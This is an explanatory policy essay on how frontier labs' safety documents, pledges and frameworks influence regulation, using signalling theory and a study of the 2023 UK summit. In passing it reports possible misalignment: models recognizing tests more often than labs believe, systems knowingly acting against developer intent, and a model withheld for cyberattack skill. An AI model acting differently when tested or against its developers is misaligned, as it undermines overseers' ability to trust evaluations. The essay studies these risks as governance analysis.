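# How frontier AI labs' safety documents reach governments and shape the terms of regulation

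## What frontier labs publish about safety, and how governments use it

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also publish safety documents: lists of open research problems, strategy papers, policies that tie safeguards to a model's capabilities, and test reports on individual models. Governments and other researchers read these documents, and officials rely on them when writing rules for a technology that only a handful of firms can build. Anthropic voluntarily published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023, and two years later California passed a law requiring large developers to publish one.

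Critics say that when governments use labs' safety documents, labs get to decide what counts as adequate safety. Judging this claim requires knowing what each kind of document binds a lab to do (often very little), who in government reads it, and what would prove that a company's text shaped an official one.

### What the labs publish

The loosest kind of document is the research agenda, a list of problems that a lab thinks somebody should work on. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, published in 2025, collects open problems that members of the company's Alignment Science team considered important, from measuring what models can do to using one AI to monitor another. The team called it a "tasting menu" and warned that it was not a list of things the team was working on or supporting. Many were directions it wanted to see progress in but had no capacity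 to pursue. The agenda therefore commits Anthropic to nothing, and officials should not read it as a work plan. Regulators should still notice some of its claims, such as the team's statement that its main reason for believing AI systems of the time posed no catastrophic risk was that they lacked the necessary capabilities. That reason would no longer hold if later systems gained those capabilities.

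In a statement of approach, a lab explains which dangers it plans to address, how, and why it expects its methods to work. Google DeepMind published its statement, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), in April 2025. It sorts the ways advanced AI could gravely harm humanity into four areas. It concentrates on misuse, where a person uses the system to cause harm, and misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. It sets aside mistakes, which Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to reduce, and structural risks, which arise when many people, organisations or AI systems interact and no single one is at fault.

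Shah and colleagues called their approach "exploratory" and expected it to change. Their paper sets out a strategy and the reasoning behind it, while DeepMind's working rules on misuse are in a separate policy, its Frontier Safety Framework. They hoped the paper would help build consensus on standards and best practices, so that competition does not weaken safety. Governments that use the paper should look closely at the structural risks it leaves out. Shah and colleagues excluded these partly because they often call for new norms or institutions, and governments are responsible for building institutions.

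Labs make firmer promises in their safety frameworks, which are policies that tie safeguards to capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) serves roughly the same purpose as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 of the Anthropic policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. One of its thresholds is an AI system that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. For each threshold, Anthropic sets out its own plan and its recommendations for the whole industry, but it writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

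In its previous policy, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals did. It dropped this commitment, arguing that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development.

Much of what still binds Anthropic under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is procedural. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research institute, reviews the February 2026 rewrite of the policy. The clearest duty it finds is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August argues at length, claim by claim, that catastrophic harm from its models is unlikely, and includes a section on ways the argument could fail. For example, models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic describes the goals in a companion document,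 the Frontier Safety Roadmap, as "not hard commitments", but promises to grade itself on them publicly. By April 2026, Anthropic (2026) had marked two of them as complete.

Even the firm commitments last only until the company changes them. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions in under three years. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. In the October 2024 version, it extended the interval to six months, on the ground that rushed testing is worse testing. That may well be right, and the company deserves some credit for reporting the lapse, but a company answering to an outside regulator could not have extended its own deadline so easily. Until OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported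 that safety experts were split over the revision, with some praising its clearer risk categories.

Labs also publish a system card with a new model, reporting the tests they ran and whether they think the model crosses a threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, with a securities filing the company made a day later. Both concern the same threshold, at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. In the card, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." In the filing, it told investors that it had determined the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the card covers one model and the filing covers where the company's research is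 heading. Still, a legislator who read only the card would not have learned that Anthropic had determined the threshold was met.

A card is a report rather than a promise, but a lab can also make promises when it launches a model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

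### Who reads them in government

Some of this material reaches legislators second-hand. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a briefing for US lawmakers from the think tank Third Way, explains what the term covers (roughly, the most capable models at a given time, though legal definitions differ) and which laws apply. Labs also write for legislators directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed five principles for a frontier AI law, including testing and auditing requirements and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

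Ministries and heads of government negotiate summit texts and make voluntary deals. The most recent major deal is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, a one-page agreement between President Trump and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*."

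Three specialised bodies read the documents more closely than anyone else in government:

- The **UK AI Security Institute** tests advanced models for the British government. It started life in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute.
- The **US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)**, another renamed safety institute, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It evaluates models to inform policymakers and works with developers on a voluntary basis. It has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine models before release.
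- The **EU AI Office** is part of the European Commission and helps to administer the EU's AI law. Sexton notes that the Commission and the Office can designate a model as a systemic risk because of what it can do, even if it falls below the law's size threshold.

CAISI and the AI Office use labs' safety documents differently because their powers differ. CAISI depends on companies agreeing to take part, so a safety framework is useful background to a joint test. The AI Office deals with companies that have legal duties, so a framework starts to serve as evidence of compliance. Labs are aware of this, and on 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework whose stated purpose is to explain how the company's practices line up with Californian law and the EU's code. The Preparedness Framework stays in place underneath it.

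### The official texts

A small set of official instruments comes up again and again in this subject:

- **October 2023: US Executive Order 14110.** President Biden's order on safe and secure AI. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
- **November 2023: the Bletchley Declaration.** Governments agreed it at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain.
- **May 2024: the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments.** Voluntary promises by leading AI companies, made around the second summit.
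- **June 2024: the EU AI Act.** A binding law, with duties for developers of general-purpose models.
- **July 2025: the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI.** A voluntary document with detailed measures for meeting those duties.
- **September 2025: California's S.B. 53**, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Newsom had vetoed a heavier bill, S.B. 1047, a year before.
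- **December 2025: New York's RAISE Act.** The state senate approved it in June, and Governor Hochul signed it six months later, after changes.
- **By June 2026: Illinois S.B. 315**, which resembles the other two state laws but keeps a duty to bring in outside evaluators.

### Tracing an idea from a lab to a law

Labs are open about wanting to influence these texts. Anthropic wrote in its log that good risk governance should be "exportable", and its current policy lists "policy advocacy" among the ways it will promote its recommendations. It is hard to prove, though, that labs have had this influence.

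One reason is that the same people worked on several of these texts. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frontier AI laws, bills and proposals, describes the process as "coevolution". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio backed S.B. 1047 in California and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford also worked on the EU code, and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after vetoing S.B. 1047. The same few companies and many of the same civil society groups, some of which shared funders, commented on nearly every text. An idea that appears in Sacramento and Brussels within a few months could have spread through any of these people or organizations.

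Influence also runs from governments to labs. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by topic and considered how each kind of work might benefit the companies. The benefits they considered were reputation, more useful products, and regulation, since a company may do research now to comply with rules later. When a lab publishes a policy because it expects a matching rule, the government has influenced the lab even though the policy came first.

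With all that in the way, it helps to put the same four questions to every alleged case of borrowing:

1. Did the lab's text come first?
2. Does the official text share its wording or structure?
3. Is there a citation, or a record of contact between the lab and the drafters?
4. Is another source equally likely?

Safety frameworks and bills both change, so any comparison has to use the version of the lab's framework and the draft of the bill that existed at the same time.

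Shared subject matter is weak evidence that one document borrowed from another, because any two documents about AI risk will mention cyberattacks. A shared odd phrase or unusual number is much stronger evidence. Most US state bills use a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training, which is far too specific to be chance, but CSIS traces it to Executive Order 14110. That shows one official text borrowing from another, but doesn't show where the order's drafters got the figure. Differences between texts can also rule out a source. Anthropic proposed its own model for a transparency law while the state bills were under debate, but CSIS found security measures in every text it compared except that one, so the security measures in the state laws did not come from Anthropic's proposal.

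On the day of the White House accord, Trump also ordered the government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, which will soon make it harder to match words in US federal documents.

The accord may have borrowed from Amodei's proposal for outside evaluation, but the evidence is far from showing that it did. In an essay earlier that autumn, Amodei had called for companies to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. In his November essay he wrote that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry." By his account, then, the lab text came first, but he claimed only a resemblance. The wording overlaps little. Basu describes "four layers of controls and auditing" that include outside evaluators and independent board oversight, which is much vaguer than what Amodei asked for. Amodei signed the accord, but so did five other companies,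 and signing it is not evidence of having drafted it. The idea could also have come from legislators in New York and California, who had put outside evaluation into draft bills in 2025.

### Why agreement is not yet capture

Even a borrowing that passes all four tests is not enough to show regulatory capture, which means industry influence that bends a policy towards private benefit and against the public interest. A critic has to establish the influence, the benefit to the company and the harm to the public, and the company's approval of a rule doesn't establish any of them.

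Companies may favor a rule because they saw it coming and adjusted, because they already do what it demands, or because it would bind their competitors. Anthropic says that it cannot follow its own industry-wide recommendations alone, and that they would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers. A law on those lines would spare Anthropic a competitive handicap and might also make the public safer, so we can't infer from the company's benefit whether the public would lose.

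The suspicion of regulatory capture has some basis. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" became law. Capture would produce that pattern, but so would ordinary compromise to win enough votes. Provisions that were dropped after companies objected are stronger evidence. The original RAISE bill required outside evaluation of models, but it met fierce opposition, and the signed law does not include the requirement. California's legislators added a similar duty to S.B. 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text.

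Those episodes are better evidence of influence than any amount of agreement, because we can compare what came before with what came after. But the companies did not always get what they wanted. Illinois kept the duty. The EU code's drafters also kept it, with exceptions, despite industry's complaint that it went beyond the Act. OpenAI publicly called for governments to license powerful models in 2023, but none of the laws listed above created a licensing regime.

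## What a published safety agenda tells a policymaker

Labs' documents can shape rules only if officials believe them, and officials have little evidence to judge them by. They can read a lab's agenda in an afternoon, but they can't see whether the lab will later spend the money or hold back the product. A lab that takes safety seriously would publish an agenda, and so would a lab that just wanted governments to leave it alone. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, starting with job applicants. Their advice, roughly, is to ask what a lab would lose by publishing an agenda it didn't mean to follow.

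### Costly signals and cheap talk

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Spence asked how an employer can tell good applicants from bad ones before hiring them. A degree can separate the two groups only if good applicants find it easier to get. If it is equally hard for everyone, applicants who face the same wages will make the same choice, and the employer will learn nothing from it.

In his example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Reaching education level y costs the first group y and the second group y/2, in money and effort. Education makes nobody more productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches some bar, y*, and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who reaches the bar ends up with 2 − y*, which is less than the 1 they would get without education if y* is above 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y*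 is below 2. So any bar between 1 and 2 sorts the workers perfectly, and experience keeps confirming the employer's belief about degrees.

Raising the bar from 1.1 to 1.9 gives the employer no new information and puts a greater burden on productive workers. Governments could make the same mistake by demanding ever more expensive promises from labs.

Spence assumed that applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, and he noted that signalling costs serve the purpose that reputation serves for more prominent players. Frontier labs, by contrast, are few and face the same officials year after year, so their record of kept and broken promises should count for something, especially since they can't revise it as they can an agenda.

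*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models what economists now call cheap talk, in which messages are free to send, bind nobody and can't be verified. A well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The closer the two sides' preferences are, the more the receiver can learn.

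Here is a small example in the spirit of their model. Suppose a model's true danger is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and an official wants precautions to match it. The lab always wants precautions 0.1 lower than that. (Both sides mind large misses much more than small ones, in either direction.) The lab can't credibly report an exact figure, because it would shade the figure down and the official would know to correct for it. The best the two can manage is a two-word vocabulary:

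- **"Low"** covers any danger up to 0.7, and the official responds with precautions of 0.35, the middle of that range.
- **"High"** covers everything above 0.7, and the official responds with 0.85.

When the danger is exactly 0.7, the lab wants precautions of 0.6, which is equally far from both responses, so it has no reason to move the dividing line. If the lab wanted precautions at least 0.25 below the danger level, even these two messages would no longer be informative, and the official should ignore the lab entirely.

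Statements that a lab can make without penalty can therefore carry some information, since labs and governments share an interest in avoiding disasters. "High" is more informative than "low" because it narrows the danger to a range of 0.3, while "low" leaves a range of 0.7. If a lab would prefer lighter precautions, a policymaker can learn more from its admissions of danger than from its reassurances.

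### How CSET applied the theory to labs

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner brought signalling theory to AI policy in *Decoding Intentions*, which CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, published in October 2023. Toner was then on the board of OpenAI, one of the companies they discuss. They define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer political, reputational or monetary losses if it backs down.

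Spence's job applicants take on the burden of education up front, whereas a lab that makes a public promise may face a penalty only if it breaks it. Spence's logic still works, because an insincere lab is more likely to break the promise and so should expect a greater penalty from making it.

The report sorts signals into four mechanisms familiar from research on conflict between states. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper on the same mechanisms, starts by noting that a failure to signal credibly can end in war. The categories also apply to product launches, where the stakes are usually lower.

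| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Examples in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | When it breaks a public commitment | Policy statements, public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Licensing and registration requirements, large investments in test facilities |
| Installment costs | In the future | Sustained verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centers |
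| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can offset them later | More interpretable models, work on industry standards |

At most, a research agenda can constrain a lab, and only if it includes something the lab could visibly fail to do.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared OpenAI's publication of a safety document with Anthropic's decision to delay a product. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in 2023, and researchers interested in the model's risks received it well. The card was less effective as a broader sign of commitment to safety, because OpenAI's release of ChatGPT four months earlier had led competitors to rush. Google, for instance, created a "green lane" to get products out faster. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. Imbrie and colleagues counted this as an installment cost, since Anthropic risked losing future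 revenue to avoid adding to the rush.

The Claude example is weaker than it seems because officials couldn't see the revenue Anthropic gave up, and a company that wasn't ready to launch would have looked the same from outside. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* does acknowledge that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that not every signal is intentional.

### A worked example

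Suppose a government's trust is worth 10 to a lab, and an agenda costs 1 to write. A lab gains 9 by publishing one whether or not it is serious about safety, so both kinds of lab publish. An official who thought there was a 50% chance that a lab was serious should still think so after reading its agenda, however good it is.

Now suppose the lab can make a promise that outsiders can check, such as letting independent testers examine every model before release. This costs a serious lab 4, because it meant to do most of the work anyway. It costs an unserious lab 15, because it would have to delay products and fix problems it would rather ignore. Promising gives the serious lab a net gain of 6 and the unserious lab a net loss of 5, so only serious labs promise. The official can now be certain that a lab that makes the promise is serious and that one that declines is not, even if it has published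 an impressive agenda.

In practice some unserious labs will bluff. If 60% of them make the promise anyway, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a promising lab is serious:

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.625

The official's estimate has risen from 50% to 62.5%, a small increase for what looked like a firm commitment. If only 20% bluffed, it would be 83%.

A lab that bluffs at a loss of 5 most likely doesn't expect to lose the full 15. If it loses the 15 only when it is caught breaking its word, bluffing is worthwhile whenever the chance of getting caught is below two-thirds (10 divided by 15). Unserious labs that estimate this chance differently will act differently, which could explain a figure like 60%. How informative the promise is then depends on how well the government can check it.

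A policymaker can also misread a lab's silence. In the example, only an unserious lab refuses to make a promise, but a real company may have other reasons to refuse. The French company Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported Mistral's reply that the index penalizes open-source efforts like its own. Mistral lets customers download its models and add their own controls, so some promises that suit a company with a closed model don't fit its business. This argument serves Mistral's interests, but it accurately describes how open models work.

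### OpenAI's promise of 20%

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses "fakeability" to mean how easily a company can send a signal without doing what the signal is supposed to indicate, and OpenAI soon provided a good test case.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company pledged to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" on the problem over four years. Every team in a lab wants more compute, or processing power, so committing a stated share of it looked like a real sacrifice.

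OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller share through the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes short of compute. Most of the sources told Kahn that the problem got worse after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

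The sources were anonymous, but later reporting was consistent with their account. Tech Brew summarized a New Yorker investigation in 2026 that put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

OpenAI probably broke its promise, but the wording makes this hard to prove. It pledged the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, called the new team its "chief basic research bet", and said it expected many other teams to contribute, so it could in principle count their work toward the 20% as well. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the last year.

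Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the amount of compute might have been modest. The pledge covered a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and labs' computing power grows quickly. If OpenAI's total had doubled every year, 5% of the 2023 amount would have been about 0.6% of the total by the fourth year.

So the pledge looked like the expensive promise in the worked example but was nearly as easy to fake as the agenda. There is also little sign that failing to deliver hurt OpenAI's standing with governments. CAISI still has an agreement to test its models, and OpenAI was among the companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026. Reputation is supposed to replace signalling costs for well-known players, but it can do so only if somebody acts on it.

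### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. The company announced the change itself. Its reason was that if a careful lab stops alone, careless labs set the pace.

The worked example gives reason to take this argument seriously. A lab gives up little by promising to pause while it has a comfortable lead, or while dangerous models seem far away. It gives up much more once several rivals have caught up. Suppose the sacrifice for a serious lab rises from 4 to 12, while the government's trust is still worth only 10. The serious lab then withdraws its promise, just as an unserious one would, so an official who watches a lab withdraw under those conditions learns very little about whether it is sincere.

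The official has learned, though, that the original promise held only while it was affordable, and pausing was always going to be difficult and expensive. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of a model release, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, had argued that if you can't see how to sue a lab or get a regulator to fine it for breaking a commitment, you should assume that it will keep its word "unless it's hard or costly".

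Critics disagree about how much the old promise restrained AI development. *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives every lab a reason to loosen further. On this view, the promise slowed the race at least a little. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, thinks it never did much. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she said Anthropic had concentrated on possible future catastrophes at the expense of present harms, and was now dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. If she is right, officials should not have been relying on the promise in the first place.

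The Center for AI Safety went further that November, when it organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers cited the February decision, and the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. This was the kind of reputational damage CSET had in mind, and it came as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. However, the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster, and the second group presumably didn't object to Anthropic dropping its promise to pause.

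Anthropic has also made costly decisions since February. In April 2026, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, it published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its skill at cyberattacks. It gave selected technology partners access so that they could strengthen their defenses first. The February change did not require Anthropic to withhold the model, and a company that cared only about sales would have been reluctant to do so. Anthropic also stood to benefit, since the partners were potential customers and a model too dangerous to release makes good publicity. Still, an official trying to judge Anthropic's intentions would learn more from its decision to withhold the model than from most of what it has written about pausing.

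Anthropic's call that June for the leading labs to slow down or pause together is much weaker evidence. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed for its stock market listing only days before, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. The timing doesn't prove anything about motive, and the larger weakness is that a call for everyone to stop requires nothing of the caller until everyone agrees. A government could test the call by proposing a binding rule along those lines and seeing whether Anthropic still supports it once the details are set.

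Companies also risk less by breaking a promise when their competitors break it too. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models. The Future of Life Institute found that all four gradually reversed their positions between 2024 and 2026 and sought defense partnerships. Anyone who switched from one of these companies to another in protest would have found that the other had changed its policy too.

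### What labs' research papers reveal

Officials could ignore labs' promises and look at what the labs study. The most careful attempt at this, by Delaney and colleagues, is now out of date. It sorted 80 safety papers that three labs published from January 2022 to July 2024, and assigned each paper to only one research area.

| Research area | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback: training models on people's judgments, including where people struggle to judge | 31 |
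| Mechanistic interpretability: working out what happens inside a model | 19 |
| Robustness: preventing failures in unusual situations | 10 |
| Safety evaluations: testing for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design: building systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous abilities | 2 |
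| Model organisms: deliberately creating small examples of deception and similar behavior to study | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety: risks from AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs: limiting the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 |

The top two areas account for 50 of the 80 papers. Companies also use human feedback, the largest area, to make chatbots more helpful and less likely to insult customers. A lab that wasn't serious about safety would still do plenty of this work for commercial reasons, so by Spence's test it is weak evidence of a lab's intentions.

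Work that brings a company no obvious benefit would be more revealing. Delaney and colleagues found few or no papers on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, and did not expect companies' incentives to work on these areas to grow much. They thought progress might be slow without help from governments, philanthropists or academia. The review is therefore more useful for deciding what to fund than which lab to trust.

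The count leaves out unpublished work, so a zero in the table doesn't mean that nobody at the three companies was working on the problem. Labs sometimes have good reasons not to publish, such as keeping their defenses secret from attackers. The reviewers also sorted papers mostly by title and abstract, and they had to correct their first version after a coding error left out relevant papers.

The field has also changed since July 2024. Anthropic's 2025 list of research directions included using one AI to monitor another, which belongs to an area where the review found no papers. The list shows interest in that area, not how much research is being done there, but it is reason enough not to quote the old shares as current.

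### What an agenda can tell officials for free

A published safety agenda can be useful to a policymaker without proving the lab's sincerity, because it also makes claims about the world, and outsiders can check some of them later.

OpenAI's superalignment announcement is a good example of what a policymaker can learn from a published safety agenda. The company said it had no solution for controlling a superintelligent AI and that its current methods would not scale to one. It planned to build an automated researcher, roughly as capable as a human, to take over much of the alignment work. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to check whether its techniques caught them. It gave itself four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical problems, and said that success would include convincing other experts that the problems were solved.

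Even an official who did not trust OpenAI could have learned from its 2023 superalignment plan that a leading lab considered aligning superintelligent AI an unsolved problem. The plan also described what evidence of a solution would look like and set a deadline of July 2027. If that evidence has not appeared by then, officials will have reason to give the next four-year plan less weight.

The admissions in a safety agenda are its most valuable part, provided that the lab would rather have reassured people. But alarm sometimes serves a lab's interests. A company raising money may want investors to hear that its technology could overpower humanity, and a company that already meets a strict standard may want governments to fear its competitors' work. An official should discount such warnings as heavily as reassurances from a lab that wants light rules. A lab can also exaggerate one danger and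 play down another in the same document.

Checking labs' claims also takes technical expertise. CNAS (2025), a Washington national security think tank, found that expertise in advanced AI remained concentrated in a handful of companies while the US government was "playing catch-up". It expected voluntary information-sharing to fall short as labs had more to lose from transparency. Labs may then stop publishing the claims that officials most need to check.

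Labs can avoid some of this difficulty by writing promises that are easier to check. OpenAI could have said how many chip-hours the 20% came to, how much was due each year, and who outside the company would be allowed to verify the total.

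## How summits turn company policies into official texts

Governments can ask labs to make promises. In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, Britain's Technology Secretary, asked the leading AI companies to write down their safety policies in time for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. The companies replied, and the government published its own paper on what good policies might contain. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks.

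Parts of the record suggest that official texts drew directly on company practice, but governments also asked for things that no company was doing.

### What Britain asked for

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) came out on 27 October, five days before the summit. It covers the same nine areas as Donelan's request and divides them into 42 practices.

| Area | Practices | Origin |
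|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling: setting risk thresholds in advance and tying safeguards to them | 7 | A new framework that some companies were starting to use |
| Model evaluations and red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 4 | Companies' July 2023 commitments |
| Model reporting and information sharing | 3 | July 2023 commitments |
| Security controls, including for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 8 | July 2023 commitments |
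| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | 3 | July 2023 commitments |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | 3 | July 2023 commitments |
| Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | 4 | July 2023 commitments |
| Preventing and monitoring model misuse | 6 | Government's addition |
| Data input controls and audits | 4 | Government's addition |

The July 2023 commitments were voluntary promises companies made to the White House. They account for 25 of the 42 practices, so more than half of what Britain asked companies about covered subjects on which they had already made promises.

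The government took care to present the list as a "potential menu" rather than a set of rules, and wrote that companies "will be best placed to determine their applicability." This wording strongly supports the view that labs decide what counts as adequate safety. But some items would have placed heavy demands on companies. The government suggested that they tell the authorities about a frontier model before training it and explain why the risk was acceptable. It also wanted outside evaluators to get versions of a model without its safeguards.

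The dates are worth setting out, because the first test of borrowing is which text came first:

- **September 2023:** Donelan sends her request. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) refers to "7 areas" rather than nine.
- **5 October:** Anthropic answers on nine areas in a letter, which it later publishes as *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023).
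- **26 October:** Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announces an AI Safety Institute. OpenAI's reply carries the same date.
- **27 October:** The government publishes its paper. A press release, the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, names six companies publishing that day: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.
- **1–2 November:** The summit takes place. A seventh company, Inflection, joins the UK government's list of replies late.

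The mismatch between seven areas and nine may be a mistake, or the request may have grown. The six areas from July plus responsible capability scaling make seven, and the government suggested the other two itself.

A week after the summit, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers said the companies had published their policies in response to the government's paper. But Anthropic, at least, had written its answers in a letter 22 days before that paper came out. Officials presumably had the letter while they were finishing the paper, so either side could have influenced the other.

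### Whom the government consulted, and what it cited

The government thanked nine organisations and four Oxford academics for commenting on drafts, discussing research questions and suggesting practices. The organisations, none of them an AI company, were the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the British Computer Society, CSET, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long Term Resilience, the Future of Life Institute and RAND. The government also said it had shown the paper to the AI companies before publication. It wrote elsewhere in the paper that it had "collaborated and engaged" with companies throughout, but it did not publish what they asked for.

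Some of those it thanked also had closer ties to the labs than the list suggests. ARC had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, and CSET's Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board. These ties don't make their advice bad, since drafters need help from people who know how the models work, but they do mean that a lab's ideas could reach the drafters without being credited to the lab.

None of the seven footnotes in the government's paper cites a lab's safety policy. Three cite work by British public bodies, such as the National Cyber Security Centre's guidance on disclosing vulnerabilities, and two cite academic work. The source closest to a lab document is *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper led by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose co-authors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The government cited it only for the point that some training data can make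 a model more dangerous.

The government's wording indicates that it borrowed from company documents without citing them. Its advice on preventing harmful outputs mentioned a "constitutional based approach" in which people guide training through a list of principles. This is Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic had described in similar words in 2022, but the government didn't name the company.

The other phrase comes from the summit itself, where Donelan chaired a roundtable on how developers should scale up their models. The chairs' notes, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), praise companies' progress on "responsible, risk-informed, capability scaling policies". Anthropic called its document a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI was then preparing a Risk-Informed Development Policy. The phrase seems to combine the two names so as not to favor either company.

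Both phrases meet the tests for borrowing fairly well because the companies' texts came first, the wording is unusual enough to trace, and officials were in contact with both firms. But the constitutional method is one example in a long list, and the roundtable notes were not government policy. The important borrowing was the whole idea of responsible capability scaling, which later became a legal duty. The government's press release said "several" companies were already putting it into action, but only one of them had published a policy when the replies came in.

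### How research agendas got in

Labs' research agendas entered the official text through the seventh area, "prioritising research on risks posed by AI". The government reasoned that frontier companies are "gatekeepers" to information that researchers need, and that only they have the computing power, data and staff for some of the work. It suggested four practices: doing safety research, building tools to defend against harms from their own systems, working with outsiders to study effects on society, and publishing the results unless doing so would be harmful.

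It listed ten topics for the first practice. Four were familiar from labs' agendas: interpretability, evaluation, robustness, and "reliability and controllability", its term for alignment. The rest were bias, privacy, hallucinations, cybersecurity, crime and other harms to society. University researchers use all these terms too, so the overlap with labs' agendas is weak evidence of copying.

The government asked for little. It didn't specify a share of budget, headcount or computing power, and it didn't rank the topics. A company could satisfy the first practice by studying how to stop chatbots from making things up, which its customers were demanding anyway, without working on how to control more advanced systems.

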